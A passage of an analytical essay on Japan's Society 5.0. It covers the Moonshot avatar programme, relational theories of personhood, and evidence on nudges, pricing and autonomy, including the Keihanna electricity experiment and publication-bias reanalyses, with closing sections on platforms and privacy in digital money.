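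Japanese relational thought also has a history that the book leaves out. In the 1930s, Tetsurō Watsuji based his ethics on the word *ningen*, the "human" in "human-centred", because its characters mean "person" and "between". Critics, including the historian Naoki Sakai, have argued that his theory gave individuals little basis for resisting the state. Their criticism is a further reason for wanting a rule about consent, though it doesn't refute co-becoming.

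### Japan's own programme for overcoming the body

The Japanese government's long-term research targets, the Moonshot Goals, are the best evidence against a simple contrast between East and West. The council that had helped to produce Society 5.0 adopted them on 23 January 2020. The first, as worded in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1*, is a society in which people are "free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time by 2050".

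The programme centres on "cybernetic avatars", which include robots and on-screen figures that people operate remotely, and technology that augments the operators. The target for 2030 is for one person to run more than ten avatars on a single task as quickly and accurately as one avatar. The target for 2050 is for anyone willing to be able to raise their physical, mental and perceptual abilities "to the top level". MEXT's *R&D Concept* (2020) for the goal refers to "cyborg and avatar technology" and, in a footnote, places the avatars in the "cyber-physical world of Society 5.0". The government's vision of Society 5.0 therefore includes human enhancement, whether or not the book's philosophers had that in mind.

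The official reasons are more modest than the title. Japan has too few workers, and the ministry wants older people and those who care for relatives or children to be able to take part in society. For example, someone who can't leave her bed could serve customers through a robot. *Moonshot Goal 1*, a web page from JST, the agency that runs the research, lists productivity and quality of life as the two problems to solve. One project, "Liberation from Biological Limitations", aims to develop avatars that people control by intention, which the system estimates partly from brain activity. Other projects would send tiny devices into the body, and even into cells, to find and treat disease.

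Much of this is assistive technology and medicine, which people who reject transhumanism could support. But augmentation to the top level for anyone who wants it is very close to what Bostrom asks for. Hiroshi Ishiguro, the roboticist who manages one of the first projects, goes further. In a conversation published by MoN Takanawa (2026), a museum in Tokyo, he says that "humans will become robots" and that technology is a second means of evolution alongside genes. This is a strongly transhumanist view from a Japanese researcher in a Japanese state programme.

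Before the government announced the goal, Matthew Gladden's *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0?* (2019) described an "apparent paradox" in making society more human-centred by surrounding people with machines that learn, decide and act for themselves. Gladden also expects the human members to change as implants and virtual worlds become part of their lives. He sorts the future members of Society 5.0 into six categories, human and non-human, and argues that all six have counterparts in earlier societies, such as the working animals and pets that took part in human life long before robots did.

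The comparison makes the robots seem less alien, but it doesn't settle whether people will remain at the centre. Gladden's warning about unequal enhancement matters more for co-becoming. He writes that if some people adopt these technologies and others don't, society could in an extreme case split into groups that live in the same place with little or no overlap between their worlds. Such groups would have few chances to become human together, even if every member had gained new abilities.

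### Where the idea went next

Nakajima has since moved away from putting humans at the centre. He edited *Hito no Shihon-Shugi* ("Capitalism for Human Co-becoming", 2021), in which scholars from several fields discuss what capitalism is. In his summary for the University of Tokyo, the last of the three stages is about enriching "human and non-human lives" after people have overcome anthropocentrism, which is hard to reconcile with a "human-centred" society. In the book, the economic historian Tomoji Onozuka analyses the good and bad sides of voluntary associations. Nakajima urges particular attention to the bad sides in his summary, which suggests he sees the risk in groups. In a lecture at the university in April 2023, he added "Human Co-flowering", a term he developed from the philosopher Toshihiko Izutsu's work on Islamic thought, and pointed out that air has value for other beings as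 well as for people.

He has also taken the idea to business. Since 2021, he has led a project on capitalism and democracy for the research institute of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. A Keidanren booklet (2025) presents a dialogue between the project and OryLab, a company that makes remote-controlled robots called OriHime to relieve loneliness. An OriHime is roughly the kind of avatar the Moonshot programme is meant to develop, but its makers judge it by whether an isolated person finds company. Judging avatars by this standard seems a sensible way to bring the two programmes together, and it would be easier to test than most of the philosophy.

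Yasuo Deguchi has developed a separate theory, "Self as WE", which he presented in March 2025 at a symposium of Hitachi's laboratory at Kyoto University. Hitachi Review's *Seventh Kyoto University Symposium of Hitachi Kyoto University Laboratory* (2025) summarises the event. Deguchi argues that the independent "I" is an illusion and that every individual depends on a "WE" that includes other people, animals, plants and even AI and robots. Like Nakajima, he contrasts this with a modern Western ideal of independence. In his slides on AI, he applies the theory to what he calls "human unemployment". He suggests that as AI overtakes people intellectually, they may lose both their jobs and their sense of being irreplaceable, which for many rests on belonging to the most intelligent species on Earth. His remedy is a "fellowship" between humans and AI.

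A paper from the Engineering Academy of Japan (2026), which uses Nakajima's term to redefine the human, is warier of AI as a companion. It argues that AI doesn't understand the text it produces, but that people are so deeply social that they treat it as another "I". It calls this an "allocated i", a self that the user assigns to the machine, as people also do with cats or even stones. The paper mentions people who have killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and the fashion for digital versions of the dead, and finds both hard to judge. Under the theory of human co-becoming, people become human through others, so it matters a great deal whether a chatbot counts as one of them.

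## Guiding behaviour while respecting free choice

Society 5.0 needs a rule about consent, because a government that wants lower emissions and cheaper care has to influence what people do. The philosophy of co-becoming does not provide one. Deguchi and Karasawa address this problem in the final chapter of H-UTokyo Lab's 2020 book, drawing on social psychology.

### From happiness to regulation

The chapter starts with what people need to be happy. In 2010 the Cabinet Office set up a commission of economists, social psychologists and other experts. The commission reported in December 2011 that well-being depends on social and economic conditions (such as income, housing and safety), physical and mental health, and ties to family and community.

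Deguchi and Karasawa expect technology to improve living conditions and health, but they are much less sure about its effect on relationships. People with more free time might spend it with those they already like and lose touch with everyone else, or they might prefer AI friends. A comfortable smart city might also end up with residents of one social class, even if its planners never intended that.

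Comfort can also harm the common good if people want more of it than limited resources allow. The chapter therefore concludes that society must regulate behaviour to some extent, and raises the question of how to do so while respecting people's autonomy.

The crudest method is to reward and punish. This costs money, because someone has to monitor behaviour and deliver the consequences, but technology could make both cheaper. Deguchi and Karasawa think rewards can backfire, and give energy saving as an example. Suppose some people already want to save energy, and the government starts to reward them for it. People look for reasons for their own behaviour, and the reward is now the most obvious one. They conclude that they are saving energy for the reward, and their own wish to save, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation, weakens.

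Pressure can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom seems under threat. Wasting energy then becomes more attractive, and people may do it deliberately when nobody is watching.

The chapter's solution reverses its first argument. If a subtle inducement leads people to save energy and they see no reward for doing so, they will attribute the behaviour to their own values. They will come to see themselves as people who care about energy, which should make them easier to guide in future. The chapter's example of such an inducement is the nudge. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used this word in 2008 for any feature of how choices are presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Setting an air conditioner to start at 28°C by default would be a nudge.

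Deguchi and Karasawa don't claim that this is easy, and they don't rule out rewards and punishments. Researchers can test their account, which predicts that people will save less once an incentive stops and that gentler methods will have more lasting effects.

### Rewards in the laboratory, prices at home

Laboratory research gives the first prediction some support. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies. A common measure was how much people kept doing an activity when they were free to do something else. Rewards for taking part reduced this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and those for doing well by 0.28. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) The effects on self-reported interest were only about 0.15.

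Cameron and Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis had found that rewards did minimal damage to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the analysis was seriously flawed. The effect is probably real but modest, and it may not apply to saving energy. The classic experiments used puzzles and games that people already enjoyed, but few people enjoy turning off the air conditioner on a hot afternoon.

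In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) tested the book's example in a field experiment with households in Keihanna, one of the Japanese government's smart-city trial sites. They wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in the area, and 691 households entered the experiment. Each received a smart meter, a display and 24,000 yen for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned 154 households to receive moral appeals, 384 to face higher prices at peak times, and 153 to a control group that got neither.

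The treatments applied for three peak hours on 15 very hot weekdays in the summer of 2012 and 21 very cold ones the following winter. The day before, the appeals group got a message asking them to use less electricity during those hours, and the price group learned that electricity would cost 65, 85 or 105 yen per kilowatt-hour instead of about 25. The savings below are for peak hours, relative to the control group.

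| Period | Appeals | Higher prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First three summer days | 8% | 17% |
| Last three summer days | about 0 | 12% |
| First three winter days | 8% | 17% |
| Last three winter days | about 1%, not significant | 15% |
| Three months after the winter trial | no saving | 8.5% |

Over the whole summer, appeals cut peak use by about 3%, while pricing cut it by about 15%. The effect of the appeals wore off within a few days, returned after a three-month break, and then wore off again, so appeals suit rare emergencies but not routine use.

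The result most damaging to the book's argument came after the trial. Households that had paid the high prices went on using about 8% less at peak times after those prices ended, when the book's argument implies they should have lost interest in saving. The appeals group returned to the control group's level. In a follow-up survey, the price group reported using air conditioners, heaters and vacuum cleaners more efficiently. Both groups had bought efficient air conditioners at similar rates, so Ito and colleagues think new habits explain the difference better than new equipment does. There was no sign of reactance. In summer, the price group also used 5.7% less in the hours just before and after the peak, when electricity cost no more than usual.

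The experiment is an imperfect test because an open request isn't quite a nudge, and a high price is more like a punishment than a reward. Fewer than 2% of the households that received the letter took part, and they may have been unusually interested in energy, although their income and electricity use resembled those of a random local sample. But the same team found that similar prices cut peak use by 15–20% in Yokohama, Toyota and Kitakyushu. The Keihanna results appeared eight months before the book's Japanese edition, but the chapter doesn't take them into account in its argument.

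### How well do nudges work?

Estimates of how well nudges proper work vary widely. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which would make nudging a fairly powerful tool. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so an average of published results tends to be too high. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected the same data for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), the average fell to 0.04.

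Maier and colleagues found that, overall, the corrected data fitted an average effect of zero and a real average effect about equally well. For nudges that provide information, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, they estimated an average effect of 0.12, but the evidence was inconclusive. Some defaults clearly work. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites research in which participation in pension plans rose from 49% to 86% when American employers began to enrol new staff automatically.

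Many critics objected to the idea of a single average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published a post on "meaningless means", and Maier's team responded in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the criticism further. The corrections assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, an average near zero would then imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. That may be true, but it is also possible that most nudges have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones. Without the assumption of symmetry, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results and expects about 72% of the significant ones to replicate if the studies were repeated exactly.

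This is a good reason to believe that some nudges work. It is less helpful to a planner with a new idea, who can't know beforehand whether it will work. The collection also contains some odd successes. The largest effect, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they were served bigger portions. Many of them finished the dish, so their scores bunched at the maximum, which inflated the figure. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

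*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) examines p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers sometimes do this, and in the nudge literature it seems to have offset 54% of the exaggeration from selective publication, presumably because it let modest results into print alongside the very large ones. The paper's estimates imply a true average effect of roughly 0.17, which is small but not negligible.

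The evidence is weaker for energy and climate. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to change behaviour without incentives. Correction reduced the average effect from 0.09 to zero. For energy use alone it fell from 0.09 to 0.005, and for appeals from 0.27 to 0.02. Nudges had the largest effect, at 0.17, but this is based on only 11 estimates and the range of plausible values includes zero. With a different set of corrections, the overall result was inconclusive. Hardaker and colleagues recommend that climate policy rely more on incentives, which is nearly the opposite of the book's advice.

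The successful defaults also fit the book's theory poorly. Deguchi and Karasawa want people to notice that they are saving energy and to attribute this to their own values. A default works largely because people don't make an active choice, so an employee who never looked at the pension form has little reason to conclude that she is thrifty.

### Freedom and the feeling of freedom

Even an effective nudge might bypass the autonomy it is meant to protect. Deguchi and Karasawa hope for "conditioning individuals' behavior without undermining the human desire for autonomy". But a person can feel autonomous and be wrong about why she acted. If planners chose the setting on her air conditioner and she thinks she chose it out of concern for the climate, she has misunderstood herself, and the strategy depends on that misunderstanding. With a high price, she can at least see what the power company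 wants and decide to pay, although a poor household has less freedom to do so than a rich one.

Defenders of nudging reply that somebody always has to choose the default. An air conditioner must start at some temperature, and if planners don't pick one with the climate in mind, the manufacturer will pick one for other reasons. This reply is strong when people know about the nudge and can easily undo it. A reasonable test is whether planners could announce the nudge, with their reasons, and still expect it to work. Automatic pension enrolment would probably pass this test, while a nudge that only affects people who haven't noticed it would fail.

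Society 5.0 would make this test harder to apply. An AI system with data on each household could send every resident a different message, so neighbours who compared their messages would not find a common policy to object to.

Deguchi and Karasawa recognise the danger, writing that some people may feel "aversion or dread" towards a society that conditions its members without their suspecting it. They ask which norms should guide such inducements, what kinds of behaviour society may regulate, and who has the right to induce behaviour in others. They suggest that benevolent planners may be desirable in a world already full of online advertising, but they offer no answers beyond a duty to keep looking for them. That is honest, but residents need to know who has the right to steer their behaviour before their city builds the system.

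The rest of the book doesn't settle the matter. The sixth chapter criticises companies for using AI for "psychological ploys", and gives the example of a customer who buys dozens of unwanted books because of Amazon's recommendations. Yet a page or two later it predicts that Society 5.0 will rest on technologies that "manage human behavior as well as energy and transport infrastructure". The final chapter also uses the word "ploys" for what well-meaning planners might do. If companies and planners use the same technique, the difference lies in whose interests it serves, so it matters a great deal who can remove the planners.

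### When the goal is inside the loop

The first chapter responds to the fear that people will passively obey AI by saying that people set the goals and AI carries them out. This makes sense when the system controls equipment such as traffic lights. It works less well when the system steers people, because the final chapter says inducements should foster the "inclinations and values" behind desirable behaviour. Residents would then bring those values to the consultation that sets the next goal, and the system could satisfy residents by changing what they want.

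Residents who vote for a goal, such as cutting peak electricity use by 10%, have not agreed to every way of reaching it. A system that learns from results might find that shame works best on some households and fear on others. Residents would have to approve the methods as well as the goal, and be able to see which methods the system was using on them.

Delegation creates another opening for manipulation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites recent experiments in which AI agents were more easily swayed than people by the way choices were presented. A resident might tell her agent to find cheap, clean electricity, but a supplier could influence the agent's choice by skilfully arranging its list of tariffs.

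### Platforms and anonymous money

The book's proposals on platforms and privacy bear on free choice because whoever holds the most data about people is best placed to steer them. In the sixth chapter, H-UTokyo Lab contrasts digital platforms with the market described by the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which prices turn what each trader knows into public information. A platform's operator instead collects what the participants know and keeps it. The operator can use this knowledge to become more efficient, while the businesses on the platform become interchangeable, struggle to make a profit, and can't go elsewhere if one platform dominates.

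The laboratory wants institutions that prevent such monopolies and points to 2019 EU rules that require platforms to treat the businesses selling through them fairly and openly. Those rules do little for residents whose behaviour a platform steers. The chapter also doesn't apply its analysis to a city-wide data system, which would itself be a platform, quite possibly with a single operator. A resident who dislikes that system would have to move house to leave it, whereas a shopkeeper can sometimes switch to another website.

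The laboratory calls personal data the most important issue in designing a data-driven society, and its main example of the privacy problem is money. The Bank of Japan can trace banknotes by serial number but can't tell who holds them or what they paid for. Digital money would record both. The laboratory still favours it, partly because handling cash costs Japanese banks, shops and restaurants an estimated 8 trillion yen a year. It also worries that if Chinese payment services such as Alipay catch on in Japan, the records of Japanese purchases will go to China.

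If people held digital yen in accounts at the central bank, the bank could see every payment. The laboratory expects the currency to fail unless people can trust that their payments stay private, so it suggests moving the money between accounts at private banks instead, at a fixed one-to-one rate with the yen. Private banks would then see the payment details instead of the central bank. The laboratory acknowledges that this gives no more anonymity than an ordinary bank account. Someone who now pays in cash would lose privacy, and her bank would gain the kind of purchase history that Amazon uses for its recommendations.
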